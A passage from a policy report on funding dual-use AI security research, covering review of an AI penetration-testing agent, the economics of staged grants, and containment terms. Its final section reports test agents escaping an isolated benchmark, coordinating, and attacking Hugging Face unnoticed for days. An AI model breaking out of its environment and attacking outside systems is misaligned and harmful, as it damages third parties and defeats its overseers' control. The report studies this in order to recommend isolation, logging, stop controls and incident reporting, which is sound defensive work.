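The funder should write down what it decided, who disagreed, and which facts the decision depended on. For security research, those facts include the AI models and public tools that reviewers used for comparison. Both will soon be out of date, and without a record of them, nobody can tell six months later whether the original reasoning still holds.

NTI suggests that funders might share records of research they refused. That would help when an applicant takes a rejected project elsewhere without mentioning the rejection. But a detailed file of rejected attack tools would be useful to an attacker, and it could harm an applicant who had done nothing wrong beyond proposing an overly ambitious project. Funders could instead share the type of project and the condition it failed to meet, and tell applicants in the call for proposals that they may do so.

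### A worked application

In this invented case, a university team asks for $300,000 over 18 months to build an AI agent that tests the networks of small hospitals that can't afford human testers. The agent would break in as an attacker would, using known weaknesses, and write a report. Twelve hospitals have agreed in writing to take part. The team plans to release the code so that any hospital can use it. It argues that similar agents are already public, so the scope clause does not clearly exclude the project.

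In its first statement, the team says the agent is "for authorised testing only", runs in an isolated environment and needs human approval for each attack. The programme officer answers "yes" to two screening questions because the team will build a system that attacks and will run an AI agent. She returns the statement because the team hasn't explained what a stronger model would change. The team revises it, and the merit panel shortlists the proposal.

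The detailed reviewers are a professional penetration tester and the head of security at a hospital group. They put five questions to the team.

| Reviewers' question | Applicants' answer | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What can your agent do that public ones cannot? | On a replica network, ours took over 4 of 10 machines. The best public agent took over 3. | A small gain, but the team used only an older model. |
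| What happens with a newer model? | We ran both again. Ours took over 8 machines and the public agent 5. | The team's software adds more as models improve. |
| Once the code is public, what stops a stranger from attacking a hospital with it? | Nothing except the licence. | The approval step prevents accidents, not misuse. |
| Who will repair what you find? | The hospitals. Four of the twelve have staff available. | Eight hospitals would get a list of weaknesses and no help. |
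| Could the hospitals benefit without a working attack? | Mostly. In our pilot, the main problems were missing updates and reused passwords. | A redesign is possible. |

The reviewers asked the team to run both agents on both models to separate what the team's software adds from what the model adds. Happe and colleagues recommend testing on at least two models for the same reason. If the reviewers had looked only at the first result, they would have seen a difference of one machine and might have approved the release. Ten machines is a small test, so the team repeated each run five times and reported the average.

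Under the outcome-based test, the agent would give attackers a new ability that they could use to cause serious harm, and fixing one hospital's weaknesses would not stop them from using it against others. The funder therefore declines the project in its current form but offers to pay for a program that looks for missing updates and weak passwords without breaking in or moving between machines. The team keeps its existing agent on the replica network, does not develop it further, and uses it only to learn which weaknesses matter most. It also moves $90,000 from development to repair staff, to be shared by the eight hospitals that have none of their own.

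The penetration tester objects to the redesign because an attacker can combine several minor weaknesses to reach a hospital's patient records, and a program that checks each weakness separately may miss that route. He also expects public agents to catch up within a year, which is plausible, since 21 of the papers in Happe and Cito's study had already released their code. The head of security replies that hospitals are slow to make repairs and would suffer most in the meantime.

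The funder sides with her and records both views, the test results, the names of the models and a condition for reopening the decision. The team can apply again if a public agent running on the same newer model takes over 8 of the 10 machines, because the team's agent would then no longer add much to what an attacker can already do.

### How reviews fail

The hospital team's first statement would have satisfied many review forms. It mentioned authorised use, isolation and human approval, but none of these would have protected a hospital outside the project. Applicants learn which phrases reviewers accept and copy them into later proposals. Happe and Cito expect something similar from the new conference rules, because authors can meet most of them by describing possible harms without preventing any. A funder can make copying harder by asking for details specific to the project, such as who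 will receive the team's findings and how many hours they have set aside to act on them. Returning a vague statement, as the programme officer did, also teaches applicants what the funder expects.

Reviewers without security knowledge may take a proposal's wording at face value, or reject a harmless project because its title contains the word "attack". NTI's screen suits non-specialists partly because it comes with a list of known pandemic pathogens. No comparable list would work for attack software, because its danger depends on what is already public and which model runs it. Non-specialists can still ask who might misuse a tool, but the panel needs someone who can tell whether the answer is true.

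A sound approval can become outdated when newer models make the funded tool more capable. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of Cochise, an attacking agent that two of them built, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. If a reviewer had approved such an agent a few months earlier because it usually failed, that reason would no longer have held. The applicants' research plan would not have changed, so a rule that covers only changes to the plan would not have required them to report anything.

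According to the DFG, some calls from Germany's research ministry require applicants to reassess the risk if a danger becomes apparent during the grant. This relies on researchers to notice and report the danger, so a security funder should also schedule its own check, assign it to a named person, and repeat the original comparison with current models. In the hospital example, that would mean running two agents on a replica network that the team has already built.

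## When funding in stages is better than a full commitment

Rerunning the hospital team's agent on newer models does little good if the funder has already paid the whole grant. With staged funding, the funder commits money in parts and decides before each part whether to continue, change the project or stop. The decision point between two stages is called a gate, and the funder writes its criteria in advance. Similarly, a funder can use an exploratory grant, which is small and short, to learn whether a larger one makes sense. The Sloan Foundation, a US research funder, uses exploratory grants to find out whether a whole field deserves a programme. These grants pay for things like workshops, prototypes and early software.

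Reviews between funding stages take time and stop some good projects, and staff may leave while they wait for a decision. Whether staging is worth these drawbacks depends on how much the funder learns from the first stage and, in security research, on how much damage that stage can do.

### What a small first grant buys

*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) illustrates the value of staging with a hypothetical start-up. It needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion; otherwise it is worth nothing. On average it is worth $10 million, so an investor who has to pay the full $11 million at once should decline.

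Now suppose a preliminary experiment can show whether the chance of success is 10% or zero, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it is 10%. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor pays the $11 million only if the experiment gives the good result, in which case the start-up is worth $100 million on average. The investor then has a one-in-ten chance of gaining $89 million, for an expected gain of $8.9 million before paying for the experiment. Any experiment that costs less than this is worth running, even though it makes a successful project more expensive.

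The whole gain from funding in stages comes from the right to stop. The gain is larger when the experiment is cheap and its results clearly separate good prospects from bad ones. An experiment that doesn't change the odds of success is worth nothing. The funder also has little to learn when all the possible outcomes are similar, so staging suits long shots better than safe projects.

Staging matters partly because even experts struggle to pick winners at the start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite records from a large and successful US venture capital firm, whose partners scored each company when they first invested. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the companies eventually did, and nearly 60% of the firm's investments lost money.

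Unlike an investor, who can lose only the money invested, a security funder also has to account for possible harm, because a dual-use project can leave the public worse off than if nobody had funded it.

### A worked example with a harmful outcome

The numbers in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars. A project costs 1,200. It has a 50% chance of producing a net benefit of 2,800 for the public, a 30% chance of producing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing harm of 4,000, perhaps because attackers get hold of a tool before anyone has repaired the flaws it finds. The benefit and harm do not include the cost of the grant. If the funder commits the full amount at the start, the expected value is:

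0.5 × 2,800 − 0.2 × 4,000 − 1,200 = −600

The funder should therefore decline. Suppose instead that it spends 200 on a first stage and pays the other 1,000 only if the project passes a gate. The gate passes 90% of good projects, but also 30% of empty ones and 30% of harmful ones.

| Kind of project | Chance at the start | Share that passes | Chance of reaching stage two | Expected benefit or harm |
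|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 90% | 45% | +1,260 |
| Empty | 30% | 30% | 9% | 0 |
| Harmful | 20% | 30% | 6% | −240 |
| Total | 100% | | 60% | +1,020 |

The funder pays for stage two 60% of the time, at an expected cost of 600. The value is now 1,020 − 600 − 200 = +220, so a project the funder should refuse under full commitment is worth starting in stages. Compared with full commitment, the funder saves 400 in costs and avoids 560 of harm, but loses 140 of benefit from good projects that the gate wrongly stops.

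This result depends heavily on how well the gate catches harmful projects. If the criteria cover only whether the technology works, a powerful attack tool will do very well, and harmful projects might pass as often as good ones. If both pass 90% of the time, the value falls to −380. The gate has to stop nearly half of the harmful projects for the funder to break even.

A gate can reduce the value of funding a safe project. For example, a threat taxonomy might have the same costs and benefit, with a 90% chance of success, a 10% chance of producing nothing and no chance of harm. Full commitment would be worth 1,320. Staging it with the same gate would be worth 1,228, because the gate stops one good project in ten and prevents little waste. A funder supporting an established group on work as harmless as the Berryville institute's should usually pay the whole grant at once.

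### When the first stage does the harm

The value of +220 is based on the assumption that all the harm comes from the second stage. That may be wrong for security research, where the first stage often produces a proof of concept, a rough version that shows an idea can work. If the idea is a new way to attack software, a rough version may be all an attacker needs.

Let *s* be the share of the harm that arises in the first stage. The gate comes too late to prevent this part, which has an expected cost of 800*s*. The rest still has to pass the gate, which lets through 30% of it:

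expected harm = 800*s* + 240(1 − *s*) = 240 + 560*s*

The value of the staged project is therefore 220 − 560*s*, which turns negative once *s* is above about 39%.

Staging limits wasted money better than it limits harm from an early proof of concept, because the funder keeps any unspent money but nobody can recall leaked code. In the example, staging saves 400 in costs whatever the value of *s*, but the harm it avoids falls from 560 to zero as *s* rises to 100%.

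If all the harm arises in the first stage, the staged project is worth −340. That is better than full commitment, which is worth −600, but worse than declining, which is worth 0. An applicant who offers to accept stages therefore improves a risky proposal but does not necessarily make it worth funding.

A funder can lower *s* by changing what the team does first. A team with an idea for a better search tool could spend the first stage reporting flaws that existing tools find, to learn whether maintainers can keep up, and build the new tool only in the second. If this reduced *s* from 60% to 10%, the value would rise from −116 to +164.

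But the funder may also learn less from a safer first stage. Reporting old flaws shows how quickly maintainers work but little about how dangerous the new tool will be. If the gate then passed half of the harmful projects instead of 30%, the value would fall back to −20. The best first stage investigates the reviewers' main concern without building the capability they are worried about. For some projects no such stage exists, and the funder has to choose between hosting the work somewhere secure and refusing it.

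### Evidence from small-business grants

The best evidence on staged public funding comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme that gives research grants to small companies. At the Department of Energy, a company first applied for a Phase 1 grant of up to $150,000 to show within about nine months that its idea worked. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million, which the department paid over two years. (These were the amounts in 2013.)

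*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported an increase from 10% to 19%. Officials had ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so Howell could compare companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were similar before the award, which makes the comparison close to a random experiment. The National Academies' review of the programme called the evidence of benefits for innovation "striking".

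*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a later report for the department, covers patents and growth. Phase 1 winners had about 15% more revenue and 19% more employees than they would have had without the award. In one statistical model, they also produced 2.5 times as many patents, with heavily cited patents counted for more. This appears in the report's summary as an increase of about 250%, but it is an increase of 150%. A second model gave an increase of only about 30%. The effect on patents is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

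Phase 2 grants did less per dollar. They roughly doubled the same measure of patents, but Howell found no statistically significant effect on revenue, employment, payroll or wages. Too few companies applied to each Phase 2 competition to compare those just above and below the cutoff, so she compared all winners with all losers. If officials chose the stronger companies, that comparison should overstate the grants' effects, which were still modest.

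In 2012, the department made 257 Phase 1 grants at a total cost of $38 million, while its 111 Phase 2 grants cost $112 million. Howell calculates that the Phase 2 money could have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 grants. She warns against treating this as a recommendation, because the prospect of a Phase 2 grant attracts companies to Phase 1, and companies in Phase 2 may be busy bringing a product to market instead of filing patents.

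In addition, 37% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, some because they had found private funding and no longer wanted to do the paperwork. Within two years, 19% of the companies that did not apply had received venture capital, compared with 8% of those that applied. Phase 2 may therefore look weak partly because some of the most promising companies had already left.

These studies support small early grants more strongly than they support gates. Every company in the data faced the same two phases, so nobody can compare them with companies that received $1.15 million at the start. More recent work has not settled this. Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence that the department's awards can prompt complementary innovation by other firms, which is a reason to value the grants but doesn't show whether paying in stages is better.

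### How venture capitalists use stages

Venture capitalists usually invest in rounds and keep the right to stop between them. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries that spent heavily on research and had few physical assets. Theory predicts this, because such companies are hard for outsiders to judge, and selling their equipment recovers little if they fail.

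Distance has a similar effect. *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors farther from a company used more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. Stages seem to replace some of the supervision that a nearby investor can do in person. A foundation with one programme officer and thirty grantees in ten countries is in a similar position, and a gate may be the only time it looks closely at a project.

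Neither study shows that research funders should copy the practice. Investors chose which companies to watch, so the patterns show what experienced people do with their own and their clients' money, not what would have happened if they had paid everything at once. Investors can also judge success by whether a company eventually sells for a high price, while a security funder may never find out which attacks its grant prevented.

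### The case for long grants

The strongest evidence against short stages comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Institute, a private US funder, tolerated early failure and gave researchers great freedom to change direction. The NIH reviewed its grants more often, set deliverables in advance and was less forgiving at renewal.

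The institute's scientists produced 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers with fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work. Both results suggest that patient funding encouraged them to take bigger risks.

The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for their earlier records and compared how each group's output changed over time. This made the comparison fairer, but the institute might still have spotted talent that the records did not show. Its support also differed from a government grant in several ways, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the length of the funding.

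*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, gives a theoretical argument that funders who can stop early can afford to try more experimental ideas. A funder that promises to tolerate early failure knows it will have to keep paying for bad projects, so it becomes more careful about what it starts. In the model, patient funders choose less radical projects, and if all funders compete to be patient, the most experimental ideas may get no money.

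The two arguments mostly concern different people. Azoulay and colleagues' evidence is about accomplished scientists, for whom the funder already has years of information. Stages are more useful for a new team with an untested idea. Freedom to change direction might lead a biologist to waste a few years, but it could also let a security researcher move from building a detector to building the attack that defeats it. A long grant for security research should give the team freedom over its methods but require it to ask the funder before developing a new attack capability.

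### What carries over to security research

Once Howell accounted for the effect of the award itself, the officials' rankings of energy companies did not predict which would succeed. Together with the venture capitalists' scores, this suggests that reviewers should be modest about what they can tell from a proposal. Security reviewers are probably no better at predicting which projects will become dangerous, though these studies didn't test that.

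Small grants also helped young companies most. Howell found that among companies no more than two years old, Phase 1 winners filed about 12 times as many successful patent applications in the next three years as comparable losers. Among older companies, winners filed 1.75 times as many, a difference that could have been due to chance. A first grant to a new security group may therefore be unusually good value. But a new group is also more likely to have poorly protected servers and no experience reporting flaws, so its first stage deserves closer attention.

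The energy grants seem to have helped because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked. Howell found that an award probably didn't act as a seal of approval for investors; nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed dismissed the idea. One winner, Oscilla Power, used its grant to test a device for capturing the energy of ocean waves and raised $1.6 million from investors six months after the award. This explanation is less reassuring for security research, where an attacker might be able to use a prototype exploit generator as it is. The same work that made Phase 1 valuable in energy therefore raises *s* in security.

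None of these studies subtracts harm from its measure of success. A company that patented an intrusion tool, attracted investors and sold the tool to criminals would have counted as a success. The Department of Energy also paid Phase 1 grants in a lump sum and did not monitor how companies used the money, and a security funder could not safely do the same. The evidence supports the claim that a little early money can achieve a lot, but it does not show whether a review between stages catches dangerous projects.

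### Objections to staging

#### Short grants lose staff

A researcher with six months of funding starts looking for another job after three. Replacing people costs money, and a team that can't promise stable work may never hire the best candidates. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models venture investment as a tradeoff in which more money at the start makes a project cheaper to run, but the investor gives up the value of waiting for information. The best arrangement depends on which effect is larger.

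In the invented example, staging keeps its value until interruptions raise the cost of stage two from 1,000 to about 1,367. That is a large margin, but a small team's costs might rise by more if it lost its only specialist.

Some of the damage comes from doubt about the funder's budget, not from the gate. In separate theoretical work, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that investors who fear a later shortage of money put in more at the start, which makes it harder to stop funding a project, and that the most innovative companies suffer most. A foundation can avoid much of this by setting aside the second-stage money when it awards the first grant, so the team knows it will receive the money if it meets the criteria. The funder can also make the gate decision a couple of months before the first grant runs out, and offer a short closing payment if it decides not to continue.

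A funder can attach a gate to only part of a project. For example, if it pays for a search tool and a repair team, it can guarantee the repair team's salaries for the full term and gate only further work on the tool.

#### Gates reward quick results

When cloud computing made it cheap to test internet businesses, investors shifted towards ideas whose prospects they could judge quickly. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that this shift reduced the relative share of innovation in complex technologies, where early tests cost more and provide less information.

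The same pressure in security research would favour attacks. A team can demonstrate an attack to a funder as soon as it works once, but confidence in a defence grows slowly because the defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. A team with six months to impress its funder might reasonably work on the attack first and leave the defence for the second stage. If the funder then stops the project, it will have paid for an attack without getting a defence.

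This is a serious objection, and better criteria only partly address it. Before releasing money for the next stage, the funder can ask for evidence about the defence, such as whether maintainers accepted the first twenty proposed fixes, and can give credit for a careful negative result. It can also refuse to count a stronger attack as progress unless the team has used it to test a named defence. But some teams working on good defences will have nothing to show after six months. The funder should give them a longer first stage, or the full grant if the attack work involved carries little risk.

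#### Delay costs more when AI moves quickly

A pause between stages can make a defence arrive too late. In the example, good projects that pass the gate have an expected benefit of 1,260, so losing about 17% of it to delay would cancel the gain of 220. Suppose that, without a pause, a tool would be useful for 24 months before new AI models made it obsolete, and that those models arrive on the same date either way. A delay of a little over four months would then make the staged project not worth starting.

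A new award would probably take longer than that, since the best case reported to the Paris Peace Forum was five months. A second stage that requires a new application and panel is therefore a poor choice for urgent work. The original reviewers can decide in a week or two if the funder has kept them available and the team has sent its results in advance.

Fast progress also makes a gate more informative. Within a few months, a funder can learn whether public tools have caught up with the project, so that releasing it would add little risk, or whether newer models have made it much more dangerous. A funder that has paid in full learns the same things but can do less about them. However, when attackers are already using a method and defenders need an answer within weeks, the funder should usually skip the gate and focus on keeping the work contained.

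#### Funders seldom stop what they have begun

Funding in stages is better than a full commitment only if the funder is willing to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe several reasons why investors keep paying after bad news. They may want a reputation for being friendly to entrepreneurs, they may have made tolerance of failure a policy, or someone in the organisation may have a pet project. Foundations have similar motives and no shareholders to object to the spending. A programme officer who recommended a grant has to admit a mistake to end it, and may have to disappoint people she will keep meeting through her work.

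In the example, continuing every project that fails the gate would lose an average of 820 per project started. If the funder overrules the gate for a fraction *k* of the failed projects, the average value per project started is 220 − 820*k*. This is negative when *k* is above about 27%, so a funder that overrules the gate more often than that would do better not to start.

The remedy is to stop by default when a project misses its criteria, and to give the decision to somebody who did not choose the project. Stopping is also easier if staff have time to find other work and the team is not penalized when it next applies. None of the studies above measures how often research funders overrule their own gates, so a funder should look at its own record. If it has never ended a grant early, it should assume that it won't end this one early either and value the project as a full commitment, which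 in the example is −600.

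## Writing stages, safeguards and stopping rules into a grant

A gate works only if the grant agreement states in advance what the team must show, who decides, and what happens to staff, code and data if the team does not pass. Several existing programmes have terms that a security funder can borrow. Some funders test a whole field with small grants before committing to it, and others fund a single project in stages.

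### Trying out a field

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) built up to its five-year, $100 million initiative with exploratory grants. In February, it announced the first $10 million, for organisations including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. When it announced the initiative on 16 July, it still planned to award another $10 million in exploratory grants before the end of the year.

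The announcement gives no criteria for moving from the small grants to the large programme. The foundation made its main commitment five months after announcing the first grants, when about half of the exploratory money was still to come, so the early grants probably had more influence on how it would spend the $100 million than on the decision to spend it. That is reasonable for a foundation that had already run a cyber programme for a decade, but a funder new to security would learn more by waiting for its first grantees' results.

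The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), a UK call for AI security research, limited early work on its most sensitive topic, autonomous AI attackers. It explained that technical research on them would not be the main focus in the first year because much of this work was speculative and could be sensitive. In the meantime, the Institute was interested in threat-modelling exercises and lessons from past incidents. A funder can copy this approach at no cost and get to know its grantees before trusting them with riskier work. The drawback is that AI attackers kept improving during the delay.

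### Paying for one project in parts

Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* typically gives between $10,000 and a little over $300,000. For longer or more expensive projects, the institute may pay in tranches and make later payments depend on progress. Grantees send brief updates on their spending and agreed milestones. This arrangement suits a funder with few staff, but the programme also covers automated red-teaming, where a team can make progress by building a better attacker. Unless the milestones require something else, the team earns its next tranche for doing so.

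The AI Safety Fund limited its 2024 cybersecurity grants to one year and $600,000. It asked applicants for well-defined milestones and for safety protocols covering both the experiments and the later effects of the findings. A short grant limits how far a project can drift from what the reviewers approved. But at the rate AISI estimated in early 2026, the length of cyber task that leading models can complete unaided would grow almost sixfold in a year, so even a one-year grant needs a check midway through.

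The Alan Turing Institute offered £50,000 to £200,000 for projects of three to six months, with an optional extension of up to a year. Applicants described the extension in their original proposal, but follow-on funding was not guaranteed. A six-month project would normally include monthly technical meetings, a progress report after two months, and a final meeting to close the project or agree on next steps.

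Describing the extension at the start lets the funder decide on it without running another competition. The call also encouraged teams to report dead ends, which makes it easier for them to be honest at a stage review. Universities had to confirm that the researchers were already on their staff, so that no project would lose half its time to recruitment. This condition disadvantages new groups, which exploratory grants are often meant to help.

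### Competitions that narrow the field

Germany's Cyberagentur, a state agency that funds security research, has divided a competition on robust machine learning into five phases. Eleven teams submitted short concepts, and a jury that included Germany's information security office and its armed forces chose five to continue, according to Cyberagentur's *Focus* (2023). Three teams reached the third phase, which ran from December 2024 to November 2025 and dealt with protecting training data. All three advanced to the fourth phase, which deals with protecting the training process. The agency plans to finish by testing the best solution in a realistic environment. Each phase sets a defensive problem, so a team can't win by producing a better attack.

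DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and patch flaws in open source software without human help. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field to seven teams, which received $2 million each, and the final took place a year later. Granted's *AI Grants for Cybersecurity Research* (2026), a guide from a company that sells grant-writing software, puts the total prize money at more than $29 million. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. (The percentages quoted earlier from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* probably describe these combined results and not one system.)

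The competition gave more points for a working patch than for proof of a flaw, which is a simple way to reward defence. After the final, DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H added $1.4 million to help teams integrate their tools into software already in use. That is less than a twentieth of the prize money, although integration may be harder than building the tools.

The rules also required finalists to release their systems as open source, and four of the seven were public on the day DARPA named the winner. DARPA set this requirement before the final, so it committed to release before it knew how capable the systems would be. Defenders gained free tools, but a funder that did the same with 2026 models would be promising to publish systems whose abilities nobody could predict.

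Germany's research ministry is about to take a similar risk. It published the rules of a new competition on 27 November 2026 (summarised by the funding consultant Michael Handschuh in *KI-Cybersecurity-Competition*, 2026). Teams will build open-weight models and agents that find flaws, judge whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. The first phase starts in April 2027, lasts nine months and pays each team up to €500,000. It ends with a live event, after which the best-placed teams can receive up to €2 million more for another 15 months. Teams may not change their members between phases.

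The teams' work must not endanger anyone else's systems. If they find a real flaw, they must report it immediately and in confidence to the manufacturer and to DFN-CERT, a German computer emergency team. At the end, they must publish their models, data and documentation. A model that is good at judging whether a flaw is exploitable may also be good at exploiting it, so the gate between the phases is a good point to reconsider release. Handschuh mentions only the ranking at that gate.

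### Which gates test for misuse

| Funder | What decides the next payment | Where misuse comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | No published criteria | No published criteria |
| Alan Turing Institute | A discussion at the closing meeting | Sensitive topic delayed; approval needed before publication |
| AI Safety Fund | No second payment promised | Safety protocols in the application |
| Foresight Institute | Progress | Not mentioned in the payment terms |
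| Cyberagentur | A jury's evaluation | Defensive topics only |
| DARPA | Competition score | Extra points for patches |
| German research ministry | Ranking after a live event | Rules of conduct while the work runs |

When the funder states a test for releasing the next payment, the test measures progress or quality. Controls on misuse apply when the team seeks funding, while it works, or when it wants to publish. A team could therefore follow every rule and still collect the next payment, even if its tool had become much more dangerous than the one its reviewers approved.

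In July 2025 the Cyberagentur (2025) announced research on whether AI can use public information to design new attacks on critical infrastructure, along with countermeasures. If one team in such a programme designed twenty attacks and one countermeasure, while another designed three attacks and stopped all of them, a gate that counts results would favour the first team.

### A model grant in three stages

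The grant below and all its numbers are invented. A university team wants to build a program that finds and repairs flaws in five open source libraries used on web servers. The maintainers have agreed to receive the findings, and ten organisations that use the libraries have agreed to report when they install each fix.

| | Stage 1: test the repair process | Stage 2: build in isolation | Stage 3: search current software |
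|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $120,000 | $330,000 | $450,000 |
| Duration | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Work | Report flaws that free tools can find; set up an isolated network | Build the program and run it on old versions of the libraries | Run it on current versions and send findings to maintainers |
| Deliverable | 20 proposed fixes and a tested network | The program, and its attempts to repair 40 flaws chosen by an outside tester | Installed fixes, and a version of the program that maintainers can run |
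| Defence criterion | Maintainers accept at least 12 fixes, and half of the organisations install each one within eight days of its release | At least 24 fixes close the flaw without breaking the software | Half of the organisations install the fixes for at least two-thirds of the serious flaws within eight days |
| Misuse criterion | The tester finds no route out of the network, and a practice shutdown works | The program stays below an agreed limit on its ability to attack | Reviewers repeat the stage 2 comparison with current models before any release |

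In the first stage, the team finds out whether anyone will install the fixes, since the rest of the work would be pointless if nobody did. The team builds no new search tool during this stage.

The eight-day limit comes from a figure Germany's interior minister gave when the country's information security office published its annual report. In 2024, defenders had an average of 61 days to close a known flaw before attackers used it, but only eight in the second quarter of 2026, according to ZDFheute's *BSI sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* (2026). The minister thought the figure had probably fallen further since, so the funder should check the limit again at each gate.

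#### A criterion that an attack cannot meet

Working exploits earn no credit under the defence criterion. Suppose one team's program finds 38 of the 40 old flaws, writes exploits for 31 and repairs 9. Another team's program finds 27, writes no exploits and repairs 25. Only the second program passes, even though the first would make a far more exciting demonstration.

Teams can still make a weak defence look good. The outside tester should choose the 40 flaws, so that the team can't fill the test with easy ones. The tester should also try variations of each original attack on the repaired software. A language model's training data may also include the public fixes for old flaws. The tester can avoid this by using flaws that became public after the model's training ended, or by planting new ones as DARPA did.

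A project that protects a machine learning system needs a different measure, since there may be no maintainer to accept a fix. For a filter against prompt injection, the funder could give an outside tester a full description of the defence and two weeks to attack it. The team passes if the tester succeeds less than half as often as on the unprotected system and the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in a hundred ordinary messages. A new attack built by the team may be useful in development, but using it to defeat an old defence doesn't count towards passing.

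#### A limit on the ability to attack

The Alan Turing Institute asked researchers how to define two thresholds for AI models. A "red line" would be an ability that signals a significantly higher risk, and a "yellow line" would be a lower threshold that leaves a safety margin. The margin allows for test errors, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and the time needed to put protections in place. The same two thresholds can be used for a funded tool.

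In the model grant, the tester runs the team's program and the best free tool on the same AI model and asks each to exploit the 40 old flaws inside the isolated network. If the free tool exploits 10, the funder might set the yellow line at 13 and the red line at 18. If the program exploits 14 flaws, the team pauses work that could make it better at attacking until the reviewers have met. If it exploits 18 or more, that work stops, however many flaws the program has repaired.

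These numbers are a judgement. With only 40 flaws, a difference of three could be chance, so the tester should repeat the runs before anyone relies on the result. But a rough threshold set in advance is much harder to dismiss than a general promise to watch for danger.

#### Payment and timing

The funder reserves the full $900,000 at the start, along with $50,000 for closing the project if it ends early. The team submits its evidence four weeks before a stage ends, and the reviewers respond within two weeks. If the team meets all the criteria, the funder pays for the next stage without requiring a new application. If the team misses one, the funder withholds the next payment unless the person responsible for the decision gives written reasons for releasing it.

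Three stages would be too many for a $50,000 grant. A small funder could keep a single gate, with one defence criterion and one misuse criterion.

### Keeping experiments contained

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 programs in which a model has to exploit a flaw to reach hidden information. The models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking thousands of steps. According to Schubert's *Eine KI spielt Hacker*, Thorsten Holz, a Max Planck director who works on the benchmark, said Hugging Face held nothing that would have helped with the test. He called the attack the first sizeable publicly documented case of a model attacking other systems on its own initiative.

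The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its August technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had not been kept isolated from the internet or from each other, and the people running the test noticed neither failure in time. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported.

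In AISI's accident, by contrast, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it responded with tighter controls and live monitoring. A rule that required isolation "where possible" would not have prevented the accident, because AISI had a good reason for the connection. The agreement therefore also has to limit what an agent can reach when researchers connect it to the internet.

#### Isolated networks and authorised targets

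The test network should have no connection to the internet unless the reviewers have approved one. Before a run, researchers can usually copy in the software and documents an agent will need. They should also keep agents apart from each other unless the experiment is about cooperation, and keep real passwords and access keys off the network. Someone outside the team should check the barriers before the first run and after every significant change, because installing a new server, for example, may open a connection that wasn't there before.

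The agreement should list the systems that the team may attack, who owns them, and the dates when permission starts and ends. The network has to block every other address, so that an agent that ignores or misunderstands its instructions to stay within the list still can't reach a stranger's computer. If a test needs the internet, the team can unblock only a few named addresses.

#### Logs and a person who can stop the work

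Logs should record each command and each attempted connection, on a machine that the agents can't alter. An attempt to reach an address outside the list should set off an alarm and suspend the run automatically. Somebody also has to watch the agents while they work. In the OpenAI case, the company learned a week after the attack ended that its agents were responsible, and a team that doesn't read its logs is unlikely to find out much sooner. Because the logs contain working attacks, the team needs to store them as carefully as the tool itself.

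The agreement should name a person and a deputy who can each stop any experiment without asking permission. Neither should be the researcher whose paper depends on the result. Both need a direct way to cut the power or the network connection, and they should practise using it. The agents should not run when neither person is available. Teams that like to leave jobs running overnight will dislike this rule, but an agent can take thousands of steps before anyone arrives in the morning.

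Before each run, the person in charge can fill in one page stating what kind of AI the agent is, who owns it, who commissioned it and what it is allowed to do. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information security office, argued in October 2026 that rules for AI agents should begin with these questions, as reported in Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. If an agent reaches an outside system, investigators can use the page to find out whom to call.

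#### Reporting incidents

A team that reaches someone else's system should stop the run, tell the owner immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours, which is also the deadline in the 2026 US biology policy. It should also report near misses, such as a blocked attempt to leave the network, since these show where the next accident might happen. The funder should promise not to punish a team for a prompt and honest report, and should end the grant if a team conceals an incident.

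Investigators may need AI to read the logs of an attack by hundreds of agents. During the investigation of the OpenAI accident, the safeguards on commercial models blocked the defenders, according to Elektroniknet's *OpenAI*. A grantee should therefore test its investigation tools on sample attack logs before the project starts. If a commercial model refuses to analyse the logs, the team can arrange special access or set up an open-weight model on its own machines.

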